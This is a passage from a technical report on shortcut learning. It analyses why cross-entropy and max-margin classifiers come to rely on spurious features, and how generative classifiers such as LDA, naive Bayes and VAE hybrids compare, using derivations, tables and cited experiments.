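The formula requires many more noise features than examples, but *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that shortcut learning can occur without this condition. They trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. Their data set is the running example with σ = 0, s = 1 and B = 10, so the core feature is a perfect copy of the label. The shortcut was right 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data.

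After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹ and the classifier got every training example right, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It got about 90% of new majority examples right and about 30% of new minority examples. It only needed to memorize the 100 or so training examples that contradicted the shortcut, and 298 noise features were enough for that, though too few to give each of the 1,000 examples its own noise direction.

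The κ formula does not apply here, because 1,000 vectors in 298 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. It would predict that the shortcut contributes only 0.66 times as much as the core feature, so the classifier would get most minority examples right. The formula therefore underestimates the shortcut's contribution when there are more examples than noise features. Slow convergence could also explain part of the gap, because even 50,000 epochs fall short of the limit.

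Puli and colleagues also prove that the max-margin solution can give the shortcut more influence than a perfect core feature. Let k be the number of minority examples. For large enough n, their theorem requires

- k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n)
- B > C₂ √(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut then outvotes the core feature, and accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance. The proof builds noise weights by adding up the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This raises the margins of those examples in proportion to d, but disturbs the majority's margins only in proportion to √d. With enough dimensions, the classifier can therefore fit the minority at little expense to the majority, and its weights are smaller than those of any separating classifier that favors the core feature.

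The theorem holds with fewer weights than examples, but only if the minority is tiny. C₁ is about 5.6 million in the proof, so an experiment with 100 minority examples among 1,000 would need more than 4 billion features to meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem shows that a classifier won't necessarily rely on a core feature, even if that feature is perfect. The experiment provides the evidence that this matters at ordinary sizes.

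### Asking for equal margins

If the max-margin solution is the problem, training needs a different target. Puli and colleagues propose uniform margins, the same for every example, which is also the ideal under spectral decoupling. They prove that on their data set, with fewer weights than examples, any linear classifier with uniform positive margins on the training set uses only the core feature.

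They test four losses, all of which penalize margins beyond some point. The first is spectral decoupling, which they argue works by evening out margins rather than by preventing starvation. The second, σ-stitch, is the ordinary loss up to a chosen margin u. Past that point, exceeding u by some amount gives the same loss as falling short of it by that amount. The third, σ-damp, shrinks large outputs before they enter the loss, and the fourth, marg-log, adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the output.

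Besides CelebA, they used Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the shortcut, and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they tuned every method without any information about the groups:

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
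| Cross-entropy | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| σ-damp | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| marg-log | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |

The improvement is consistent across losses and data sets, though each figure is an average of only two runs. Puli and colleagues also gave each class its own settings, so some of the gain may come from correcting for rare classes, as with spectral decoupling on CelebA.

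Cross-entropy did much better when Puli and colleagues used group labels for tuning, reaching 72.8% on CelebA. Its result there varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. The best model had not been trained to the limit. It came from epoch 13 of a run with large values of both settings, when the loss was still around 0.4 in both the majority and the minority. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings made training too unstable for margins to grow, which had much the same effect as their losses.

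Uniform margins don't prevent shortcut learning if the classifier can memorize the whole training set. In the running example with n = 32, the max-margin solution already has a margin of exactly 1 on every training example, yet at B = 2 it still gets most new minority examples wrong. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that uniform-margin classifiers are no longer unique once weights outnumber examples, so something else must determine which one training finds. All their image and text experiments used networks with more weights than examples, trained with weight decay, so their theorem doesn't explain the gains in the table.

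### Learned but underweighted

In all these linear examples, the core feature is one of the inputs, so the classifier only has to give it enough weight. A neural network has to compute its features first. It could fail by never computing the core feature, or by computing it but giving it too little weight in the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the computed features.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2022 that retraining the last layer is enough to make a classifier robust to spurious correlations. Their method, as Li and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes a trained model on data balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If changing only the last layer restores accuracy on the minority groups, the earlier layers must already have been computing something close to the core feature. The 2026 analysis of networks trained on joined digits and photographs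 also supports this, since it found features from the photograph inside networks whose output seemed not to depend on it.

Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment shows how much it matters how the final classifier weights its features. They passed the photographs through a fixed, pretrained network and trained logistic regression on random combinations of its outputs, counting examples from minority groups more heavily. With 90 combinations, the classifier got 26.6% of the worst group wrong. Classifiers with enough combinations to fit the training set perfectly got at least 42.4% wrong. The underlying features were the same, so the larger classifiers had the information they needed but didn't use it. However, the shortcut played no part in training those features, so the experiment can't show that a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch would have learned them.

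Li and colleagues did train from scratch, and their comparison includes a version of the retraining method. It scored 31.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 32.2% for ordinary training. The low score is weak evidence that the core features were missing, because Li and colleagues balanced the data by class and not by group. The background therefore still predicted the label, so retraining did not push the classifier to stop using it.

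Some networks trained with cross-entropy therefore do learn the core features but give them too little weight, so the claim that cross-entropy training never learns them is too strong. For these networks, an objective that forces the model to represent the whole input supplies features they already have. Any advantage of a generative classifier over these networks would have to come from how it weights the features when it classifies.

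## Why can a likelihood objective not stop at the easy feature?

Under cross-entropy, all features contribute to one margin, and once that margin is large, none of them gets much gradient. A generative classifier's loss, −log p(x|y), has no such margin. Li and colleagues argue only in words that such a model "cannot stop at just the spurious features", but a short calculation confirms it if the features are independent within each class.

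### One term per feature

Features are independent within a class if, for examples with the same label, knowing one feature tells you nothing about the others. The Gaussian data set has this property, because each feature depends only on the label and its own random draw. The probability of an input is then the product of the probabilities of its features, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

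−log p(x|y) = −Σ log p(xᵢ|y).

A classifier that makes this assumption is called naive Bayes. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) shows that its log-odds are also a sum. The terms are the log ratio of the class shares and, for each feature, the log ratio of that feature's densities in the two classes.

With 1,024 noise features, the training loss has 1,026 terms, one of which is for the core feature. Modeling the shortcut perfectly does not change that term.

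Suppose the model describes the core feature in class +1 by a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v. An example with core feature x then adds

(x − μ)²/(2v) + ½ log(2πv)

to the loss. Averaged over the training examples of class +1, the gradient with respect to μ is

(μ − x̄)/v,

where x̄ is the average core feature of those examples. This is the remaining estimation error divided by the variance. It contains neither B nor anything the model has learned about the shortcut.

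Under cross-entropy, by contrast, the core weight's gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), and the margin m includes the shortcut's contribution. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) writes logistic regression in a form that shows where this coupling comes from. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the features, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by a normalizing constant Z(x), the sum of these exponentials over the classes. Z(x) contains the weights of all the features, so the gradient for any one weight depends on the rest. Each feature's Gaussian density, however, has its own normalizing constant, √(2πv).

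### The same path for every B

The difference shows up clearly in the earlier example with two features that always agree (σ = 0, ρ = 1 and no noise features). Let all weights and means start at zero, with a learning rate of 0.01. The model's variance is fixed at 1, since the true variance of zero would make the density infinite. Each step then removes 1% of the remaining error in the class mean, whose correct value is 1:

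| Steps | Core class mean, B = 1 | Core class mean, B = 5 | Core weight under cross-entropy, B = 1 | Core weight under cross-entropy, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 0.24 |

A class mean and a weight are different quantities, so the useful comparison is between B = 1 and B = 5 under the same loss. After 500 steps, the core weight under cross-entropy is 83% smaller with the larger shortcut (B = 5) than with B = 1, while the class mean is the same in both cases.

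The Gaussian loss with a fixed variance is a squared error, but replacing a classifier's cross-entropy with squared error does not ensure that it learns the core feature well. *Gradient Starvation* points out that squared error makes the training dynamics of a linearized network linear, and that earlier work splits them into independent directions. But one direction can mix the core feature with the shortcut, as it does here. If a linear classifier with core weight a and shortcut weight b minimizes (1 − a − bB)²/2, both weights stop growing when a + bB reaches 1. For B = 5, the core weight stops at 1/26, or about 0.04.

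The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), has the same problem. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that it solves classification tasks much faster than cross-entropy, because its gradient stays strong until a training example is fitted. But here, training with it still stops at a core weight of about 0.04.

A generative model can't stop at the easy feature because it has to predict every feature, not because of the shape of its loss. In a classifier, all the features help to predict a single label, so once that prediction is good enough, the classifier has nothing left to learn from.

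### Slow learning without starvation

Because the gradient is divided by the variance, features with a large variance take longer to learn. Suppose the model uses the true variances at the base values and treats the shortcut as Gaussian too. The shortcut's mean in class +1 is then 0.8B and its variance is 0.36B². With a learning rate of 0.01, removing 99% of the initial error takes

- 8 steps for the core feature (variance 0.0225)
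- 164 steps for the shortcut if B = 1 (variance 0.36)
- 4,143 steps for the shortcut if B = 5 (variance 9).

A larger B speeds up learning of the shortcut under cross-entropy but slows it here. This order is not guaranteed, because a core feature with a standard deviation of 3 would also need 4,143 steps. Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, because gradient descent diverges on any feature whose variance is less than half the learning rate. One feature with very low variance can therefore slow the learning of all the others. If the model also has to learn the variances, these speeds change during training.

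A model trained with a likelihood objective still learns the slow features. The error on each one shrinks by the same fraction at every step, whatever the model has learned about other features. But under cross-entropy, a large margin from one feature slows the learning of all the others.

The two losses also behave differently once training has finished. Under cross-entropy, the gradient from each separable example shrinks toward zero. In the Gaussian model, the gradients average to zero when μ equals x̄, but a single example still has a gradient of (μ − x)/v, typically about 6.7 in size at σ = 0.15. Li and colleagues note that the gradient from a single example doesn't go to zero in a generative classifier, since there is always a way to make that example more probable. Large gradients on individual examples therefore don't show that a model is still learning, because they persist after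 it has learned the class mean exactly.

### Features that depend on one another

Neighboring pixels and successive words are far from independent, even within a class. The loss still splits into one term per feature, by the chain rule of probability:

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎, y),

where x₍<ᵢ₎ stands for all the features that come before feature i. This holds for any distribution and any ordering of the features. An autoregressive text model trains on this sum directly, with one term per token.

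Diffusion models use a different loss, but it also covers everything they receive. Li and colleagues first compress each color image of 256 by 256 pixels into 4,096 numbers, and the loss adds up the squared errors in predicting the noise on all of them. If the compression discards a detail, the diffusion model does not have to model it.

Dependence between features weakens the argument in two ways. First, the model may predict a feature from other features instead of from the label, so it can assign high probability to every word in a comment without learning how those words relate to the label.

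Second, the earlier derivation gave each feature its own parameters, but a neural network uses the same weights to compute many terms. An update that improves one term can help or harm another. If the network is small or training is short, most of its capacity may go to the terms that reduce the loss most, and these may not be the ones that distinguish the classes.

### An earlier version from question answering

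Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, made much the same argument six years before Li and colleagues. They observed that a model can learn to answer "What colour is the grass?" with "green" without looking at the image. Once it is confident in that answer, a discriminative loss provides no incentive to learn more from the example. Their model instead learns to generate the question from the answer and its context, which may be an image or a document. With a for the answer, c for the context and q₁, q₂, … for the words of the question, the loss is

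−log p(a|c) − Σ log p(qₜ | a, c, q₍<ₜ₎).

The model has to account for every word of the question, even when the answer is obvious. To give "grass" a high probability, for instance, it has to connect the word to the image.

They tested this on biased subsets of SQuAD, a collection of questions about passages of text. In the training examples, the answer was the only number, the only date or the only person in the passage, so a model could find it without reading the question. The validation passages contained several candidates of the right type. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer:

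| | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | 58.5% | 64.7% | 53.1% |
| BiDAF (discriminative) | 33.0% | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| QANet (discriminative) | 32.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Generative model's answer prior, without the question | 37.2% | 35.6% | 32.6% |

The discriminative models did about as well as a method that isn't given the question. We would expect this if the argument is right, but these models differ from the generative ones in architecture as well as loss, so the loss may not account for the whole gap.

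Lewis and Fan also ran into the first of the two problems with dependent features. They warn that the model can become a good language model of questions while ignoring how a question depends on its answer. Generative training pairs questions only with their correct answers, so it doesn't train the model to reject wrong ones. They therefore added a second stage, which trains the model to make the question more probable given the correct answer than given up to 100 plausible alternatives. On the ordinary SQuAD development set, this raised the share of exact answers from 72.3% to 76.8%. The same model trained only with the second, discriminative loss reached 64.5%, so generative training evidently taught it something useful that the discriminative loss alone did not.

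### How much each feature counts

A model could learn every feature and still rely on the shortcut when it classifies. Li and colleagues recognize this and also hypothesize that generative classifiers favor features that consistently agree with the label.

The Gaussian data set shows how this could work. A feature with means +μ and −μ in the two classes and the same variance v in both contributes 2μx/v to the log-odds. At the base values, a core feature value of 1 contributes 2/0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut, treated as Gaussian, contributes (2 × 0.8B × B)/(0.36B²), or about 4.4. B cancels, so making the shortcut larger does not increase its influence. If the model correctly represented the shortcut as a two-valued feature, its contribution would be smaller still, at log 9 or about 2.2. Under both treatments, the core feature easily outweighs the shortcut on a typical minority example.

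A feature affects the classifier's prediction through the ratio of its densities in the two classes. Li and colleagues describe the mechanism somewhat differently, suggesting that the classifier gives a feature less weight when its learned probability under the correct label is low compared with that of other features. Taken literally, this cannot be the rule, because a probability density depends on the units of measurement. Recording a length in centimeters instead of meters divides its density by 100 in both classes, which leaves the ratio and the prediction unchanged.

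Li and colleagues' hypothesis also helps only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut during training. They expect this to be true by definition, but a lasting relation to the label can still be noisy. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a preference for consistency would favor color.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, argue that modeling the whole input can itself lead a classifier to rely on a shortcut. On data much like the running example, they trained a generative chain-rule model with Gaussian outputs and a cross-entropy network of nearly the same size. The generative model was less accurate, both overall and on the worst group. They argue that a strongly correlated shortcut becomes part of what the model learns about each class, so examples that contradict it get a low likelihood and the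 model misclassifies them.

However, a low likelihood under the correct class causes an error only if the likelihood under the wrong class is higher. At the base values of the running example, an exact model of the shortcut shifts the log-odds of a minority example by 2.2 towards the wrong class, while the core feature shifts them by about 89 towards the right one. An exact density model would therefore classify almost all minority examples correctly. If a trained model fails on data with a core feature this consistent, it must have estimated the densities badly. A neural network can do this, and the calculation with independent features does not rule it out.

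### Four premises

The case for generative classifiers therefore depends on four premises:

1. **The loss has a term for every feature.** The chain rule guarantees this for an autoregressive model, but only for information that reaches the model.
2. **Learning one feature does not crowd out another.** This is true when each feature has its own parameters. It may fail in a network whose features share weights and compete for limited capacity.
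3. **The model learns the link between each feature and the label.** If the features are independent within each class and the model treats them separately, the label is the only thing it can use to predict them. Otherwise, other features can take the label's place.
4. **The final prediction weighs the features well.** Accurate densities give each feature the weight that its evidence in the training distribution deserves. That protects against the shortcut only if the core feature provides stronger evidence, and inaccurate densities can get the weights wrong even then.

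## Does modeling a feature mean using it to classify?

A generative classifier can model a feature perfectly and then give it no weight when it classifies. The noise features in the running example have the same distribution in both classes, so they cancel out of the log-odds. The weights on the other features reflect the training data and may be wrong after deployment.

The fourth premise, that the final prediction weighs the features well, can therefore fail even if the other three hold. We can test it on its own by assuming that the classifier has learned each class's distribution exactly.

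### The log-odds of a perfect model

Let c be the value of the core feature. The two classes are equally common, so the log-odds have one term for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The core term is 2c/σ², by the earlier formula for a Gaussian feature.

The shortcut equals +B with probability ρ in class +1 and 1 − ρ in class −1. Observing +B therefore adds log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the log-odds, and observing −B subtracts it:

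log-odds = 2c/σ² ± log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

So a perfect generative classifier still uses the shortcut unless ρ is exactly 0.5. Minimizing cross-entropy gives the shortcut's evidence the same weight. *Complexity Matters* (2024), a paper on how networks learn features when the data contain spurious correlations, proves that a model given only the shortcut minimizes cross-entropy by outputting log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) times the shortcut's prediction. At ρ = 0.9 this factor is 2.2, the margin at which the majority's and the minority's pulls on the shortcut weight balanced in the earlier example.

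How much 2.2 matters depends on σ. At σ = 0.15, a core value of 1 contributes 89. If the shortcut equals −B, the classifier predicts +1 when the core value exceeds 0.025 instead of 0. This raises the error rate on minority examples from one in 76 billion to one in 25 billion, a difference too small to notice. The shortcut would outweigh a typical core value only if it disagreed with the label in fewer than one example in 10³⁸.

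At σ = 0.6, a core value of 1 contributes only 5.6, and the threshold moves to 0.40. The exact rule then has these error rates:

| ρ in training | Majority | Minority | Average on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 38.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For any value of ρ, the first row also describes a classifier that uses only the core feature. Compared with that classifier, the exact rule at ρ = 0.9 roughly halves the average error but more than triples the error on the minority.

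The last row would be the same for any σ, because if no training example contradicts the shortcut, log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) is infinite and a perfect model follows the shortcut regardless of the core feature.

For any ρ below 1, the shortcut matters only because the core feature is noisy. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) makes the general point that when the features determine the label, the best predictor depends on how the inputs are distributed only if the classifier observes those features with noise. In the running example, the best rule depends on the training value of ρ whenever σ is above zero, so it is no longer the best rule once ρ changes.

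### Why the best rule on average hurts the minority

If σ = 0.6 and an input has a core value of 0.2 and a shortcut value of −B, the core feature favors +1 by about 3 to 1 and the shortcut favors −1 by 9 to 1. The combined odds are about 3 to 1 for −1, so the exact classifier predicts −1 and is right on three quarters of such inputs. The other quarter are minority examples, and it gets them all wrong. It can't avoid this, because nothing in the input distinguishes them from the majority examples.

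Out of 1,000 examples, a classifier that uses only the core feature gets about 43 majority examples and 5 minority examples wrong. The exact rule gets 9 majority examples and 16 minority examples wrong. It makes 34 fewer errors on the majority but 11 more on the minority, which improves average accuracy but lowers worst-group accuracy.

If the classifier could see the group, the best rule would give the shortcut weights of opposite sign in the two groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) derives this for a model in which the shortcut and the core feature are both Gaussian with a variance of 1. The class means are ±μₛ for the shortcut and ±μ꜀ for the core feature. The best weights on the two features are proportional to (μₛ, μ꜀) where the shortcut agrees with the label and to (−μₛ, μ꜀) where it disagrees. A single rule has to use the same weights for both groups,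 and training on a set in which 90% of the examples belong to the majority moves those weights towards the first pair.

In the running example, ignoring the shortcut gives the lowest possible worst-group error. A rule that uses only the core feature has an error rate of 4.8% in both groups. No rule can bring the average of the two groups' error rates below 4.8%, because that average is the overall error rate the rule would have if the groups were equally large, and the shortcut would then carry no information about the label. The higher of the two rates is at least as high as their average, so every rule has a worst-group error of at least 4.8%.

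How much this matters after deployment depends on how far the correlation falls. The exact rule for ρ = 0.9 makes fewer errors than a rule that uses only the core feature, as long as the shortcut agrees with the label in at least 74% of new examples. If the correlation disappears, the exact rule errs 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the core-only rule.

A better density model would not help here, because the shortcut is evidence about the label in the training distribution, and a model that ignored it would fit that distribution worse. We call the other feature core because we expect it to keep predicting the label in future data, and the training examples contain no information about whether it will.

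### Both kinds of classifier have the same limit

The exact log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, with weight 2/σ² on the core feature, log(ρ/(1 − ρ))/B on the shortcut and zero on the noise. Logistic regression can therefore represent the log-odds exactly. Its expected cross-entropy is lowest when its predicted label probabilities equal the true ones, so with unlimited data and enough training it reaches the same p(y|x) as the perfect generative classifier. Like that classifier, it would get 15.7% of the minority wrong at σ = 0.6.

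The same holds for any pair of models flexible enough to represent the true distribution. If a generative classifier is more robust than a discriminative one, the difference must come from the finite training set, the optimization or the form of the models.

In the running example, training on a finite set gives the shortcut much more weight relative to the core feature. At σ = 0.15 and B = 2, the exact rule weights the shortcut 0.012 times as heavily as the core feature, while the max-margin solution for 32 examples weighted it 1.42 times as heavily.

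Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied how quickly the two kinds of classifier reach their limits as training data grows. They compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with a version of naive Bayes, which is generative, that also produces a linear rule. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes because it finds the best linear rule, while naive Bayes may find a worse one if its assumptions are false.

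But naive Bayes can get close to the error it would have with unlimited data using far fewer training examples than logistic regression needs to get close to its own. Under certain conditions, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of features. Ng and Jordan therefore expect naive Bayes, the generative classifier, to do better on small training sets and logistic regression, the discriminative one, to catch up or overtake it on large ones.

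The proof of the logarithmic rate assumes, among other things, that a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the label. In the running example, only two of 1,026 do, so the theorem offers little reassurance there and a direct estimate is more useful. Suppose naive Bayes has the correct variances and estimates the class means from 32 examples. By chance, the estimated means of the noise features will differ slightly between the classes, and together these differences shift the log-odds of a new example by about 11 in either direction.

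At σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes 89, easily outweighing both the noise and the shortcut. At σ = 0.6, it contributes 5.6, about half as much as the noise. The head start on small data sets is therefore large when the core feature is very consistent, but may be small when it isn't.

A generative classifier can also do badly because its model has the wrong form. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Bishop and Lasserre (2007) drew two classes of points from horizontally elongated Gaussians and fitted a circular Gaussian to each class. Only four of the 400 points had labels. The purely generative model put its decision boundary at right angles to the correct one, because fitting the overall spread of the points affected the likelihood more than fitting the four labels did. With a model of the right shape, these two goals would not have conflicted.

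Kasa and colleagues may have had this kind of problem. In their Gaussian data, the shortcut has two peaks within each class, one for the majority and one for the minority, and a model with Gaussian outputs cannot represent two peaks. More training data did not fully remove their generative model's reliance on the shortcut, as one would expect if the model's form was part of the cause. LDA has a similar mismatch on the running example, since it fits a Gaussian to a shortcut with only two values.

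### Modeling the input without using the model to classify

The classifiers discussed so far use their model of the inputs to make predictions. A hybrid model learns p(x) as well as p(y|x) but classifies with p(y|x) alone. If generative training helped simply because the model has to account for the whole input, a hybrid should benefit too.

In the simplest hybrid, it can't. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, considered a model with one set of parameters θ for the classifier and an independent set θ′ for the inputs. Leaving out the priors on the parameters, its log-likelihood is

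Σ log p(y|x, θ) + Σ log p(x|θ′).

Only the first sum contains θ, so the best θ is the one that discriminative training would find. Even if the model describes every pixel of the photographs, the classifier will be the same. The earlier points about starvation and memorization therefore still apply.

The second sum has an effect only if something connects the two sets of parameters. Bishop and Lasserre connect them through a prior that pulls θ and θ′ together. If the prior forces them to be equal, the result is an ordinary generative classifier, and if it leaves them independent, the result is a discriminative one. In the example with elongated classes, the most accurate classifiers lay between these extremes. They also point out that a correct generative model would gain nothing from separate parameters, and conclude that the generative model must be wrong about the data when discriminative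 training does better.

Neural hybrids usually connect the two tasks by sharing weights. A network that has to model the input may compute features that a pure classifier would not, but its output layer can still give them no weight. The evidence on whether sharing helps is mixed. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues found that adding p(x) to the training objective made almost no difference to performance on the worst group, while Kasa and colleagues found that text models trained in a similar way often did better on the worst group than purely generative classifiers.

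### The blue patch

*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested hybrids directly, using variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from that vector. The training loss penalizes both reconstruction errors and the amount of information in the latent vector. To turn a VAE into a classifier, one can train another network to predict the label from the latent vector.

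Yang and colleagues added a blue patch to CelebA photographs of the positive class, which gave the classifier an easy shortcut. The VAE has to encode both the face and the patch to reconstruct the photographs, so the latent vector contains the information needed for the intended task. Generative modeling still did not prevent shortcut learning, because the part of the network that predicts the label trains on cross-entropy and can reduce that loss using only the patch information in the latent vector.

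This refutes the claim that representing the whole input protects a classifier by itself, but not Li and colleagues' version of the argument, because their classifiers have no separate prediction step that could use the patch and ignore the face. However, a generative classifier might not have done better on these images. If every photograph of the positive class has a patch and no other photograph does, ρ is 1, and even a classifier with exact densities follows the shortcut. A fairer test of Li and colleagues' argument would include some training images in which the patch indicates the wrong class.

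### Separating the shortcut from the rest

Although generative modeling alone did not solve the problem, Yang and colleagues found a use for it. They observed that networks tend to encode shortcuts with very little information, and they designed Chroma-VAE to exploit this:

1. Split the latent vector into a small part and a large part.
2. Train the VAE together with a classifier that sees only the small part. The easiest way for this classifier to succeed is for the encoder to put the shortcut there.
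3. Discard that classifier and train a new one on the large part.

The decoder receives both parts, so the large part still has to encode whatever the small part leaves out. Encoding the shortcut a second time would hardly improve the reconstruction, and the loss penalizes the extra information, so training should favor keeping the shortcut out of the large part. If the separation works, the second classifier can't use the shortcut, because its input doesn't contain it.

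Here the model of the input preserves the features that the first classifier doesn't need, so that a second discriminative classifier can learn from them. The model isn't used to compare likelihoods between classes, as it would be in a generative classifier.

For their benchmark on CelebA, Yang and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training set. Their figures are therefore not comparable with the usual worst-group results, which come from training sets that include blond men. The task is also harder in principle because, with no counterexamples in training, gender and hair color predict the label equally well, and neither a likelihood nor a cross-entropy loss shows which one will still predict it on new data.

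Chroma-VAE resolves the tie by assuming that the simpler feature is the shortcut. This assumption fits a colored patch, but the training data cannot confirm it. If the core feature were simpler, the same procedure would put it in the small part of the latent vector and leave the second classifier with the shortcut.

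## What does the comparison of two linear classifiers on Gaussian data show?

A perfect density model weights each feature according to the evidence it provides, but no classifier learns perfect densities from 32 examples. Li and colleagues therefore compared a generative and a discriminative classifier on finite training sets drawn from the running example. Both classifiers are linear and can represent the same decision rules. They differ only in how they fit the weights.

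The discriminative classifier is logistic regression without weight decay, which ends up at the max-margin solution because the data are separable. The generative classifier is LDA. From the training examples it estimates the two class means, μ₊ and μ₋, and one covariance matrix Σ for both classes, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. If the classes are equally common, its weights are

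w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

When the features are independent within each class, this amounts to dividing the difference between a feature's class means by the feature's variance.

LDA computes its weights from averages, without gradient descent, so gradient starvation cannot affect it. The max-margin solution also doesn't depend on how quickly training reaches it. The comparison is therefore between the methods' final solutions, and it provides little evidence about gradient starvation.

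### LDA wins at σ = 0.15 and loses at σ = 0.6

The main experiment used 1,024 noise features with s² = 0.36, along with the base values ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.15. Li and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 16 to 4,096 examples and repeated the experiment with 25 random seeds. They don't state the value of B.

The two classifiers had similar average accuracy, but LDA did much better on the minority group. Its accuracy was almost the same in both groups, while logistic regression had a large gap. The gap arose because logistic regression put substantial weight on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples, whereas LDA put almost none on it with as few as 16. Logistic regression also gave the noise features more weight than LDA, and it reached a good average accuracy only by relying on the shortcut.

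When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression both on average and on the worst group. They suspect that the variance of the core feature matters most, and they interpret the two results together to mean that LDA favors features that consistently agree with the label.

That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why LDA has this preference or why it loses so clearly at σ = 0.6. The data set is simple enough to answer both questions with calculations. Those below were done for this report and do not come from Li and colleagues' paper.

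### LDA's weights with unlimited data

With unlimited data, LDA's estimates of the means and variances are exact. As in the formula for the max-margin weights, let m = 2ρ − 1 be the correlation between the shortcut's sign and the label. The two informative features then have these properties:

- The core feature has class means of ±1 and a variance of σ², so its weight is 2/σ².
- The shortcut has class means of ±mB. Its square is always B², so its variance within a class is B² − m²B² = (1 − m²)B², and its weight is 2mB/((1 − m²)B²) = 2m/((1 − m²)B).

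The noise features have the same mean in both classes and get no weight. Dividing the shortcut weight by the core weight gives

mσ² / ((1 − m²)B).

At the base values, this ratio is 0.05/B. It falls as B grows, whereas the max-margin ratio for 32 examples rises with B until B reaches about 5.7. A feature's influence on the output is its weight times its size, so the table also compares the two features' contributions:

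| B | Weight ratio, LDA | Weight ratio, max-margin | Contribution ratio, LDA | Contribution ratio, max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 1.42 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 1.87 | 0.05 | 5.6 |

Under LDA, the shortcut contributes a twentieth as much as the core feature, whatever the shortcut's size. At σ = 0.15, this contribution is too small to visibly affect accuracy.

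The table gives LDA unlimited data and logistic regression only 32 examples, which favors LDA. With unlimited data, logistic regression would reach the exact log-odds, and its weight ratio would be about 0.025/B, half of LDA's. So B affects logistic regression only because the training set is finite.

### Why the size of a feature doesn't matter to LDA

Multiplying a feature by 10, like the earlier change from meters to centimeters, does not change LDA's predictions. The difference between the feature's class means grows by a factor of 10 and its variance by a factor of 100, so LDA divides the feature's weight by 10. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give the LDA rule in terms of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from a class mean relative to the spread within the class. Changing units does not affect this distance.

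The max-margin solution has no such protection, because it favors small weights and a larger feature needs a smaller one.

Li and colleagues chose LDA over naive Bayes because LDA's predictions do not change when the data is rotated, which they think gives it the least built-in bias among common linear generative classifiers. The max-margin solution is also unaffected by rotation, but unlike LDA, its predictions can change when the features are rescaled. This difference matters here because B is only a scale in this data set.

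Kasa and colleagues cite Hermann and colleagues (2024), who describe the bias towards a shortcut as depending on its predictivity and its availability. In these terms, the bias of LDA with unlimited data depends only on the shortcut's predictivity (ρ), while the bias of the max-margin solution also depends on the shortcut's availability (B).

### Giving logistic regression the same units

If feature scale explains the difference, logistic regression should do much better when each feature is divided by its standard deviation within a class, which is 0.15 for the core feature, 0.6B for the shortcut and 0.6 for each noise feature. This rescaling moves the core feature's class means from ±1 to ±6.7 and the shortcut's two values to ±1.7 for any B.

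In these units, with 32 examples and 1,024 noise features, the shortcut contributes 0.05 times as much as the core feature to the max-margin classifier, the same as under LDA. The estimated error rate on new examples is far below 1% in both groups, compared with 46% on the minority in the original units at B = 1. The classifier is still discriminative, trains on the same 32 examples, and memorizes part of each one, but the core feature is now so large relative to the noise that the memorization hardly matters.

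The usual way to standardize a feature is to divide it by its overall standard deviation, ignoring the labels. The core feature's standard deviation is about 1, because most of its variation comes from the difference between the classes. The shortcut's size becomes 1, so B no longer has any effect. But the noise features grow to a standard deviation of 1, which makes memorization easier, and the estimated average accuracy falls to 61%. Removing arbitrary scales is therefore not enough. The classifier also needs to account for how much each feature varies within a class, since a small variance marks the core feature as consistent.

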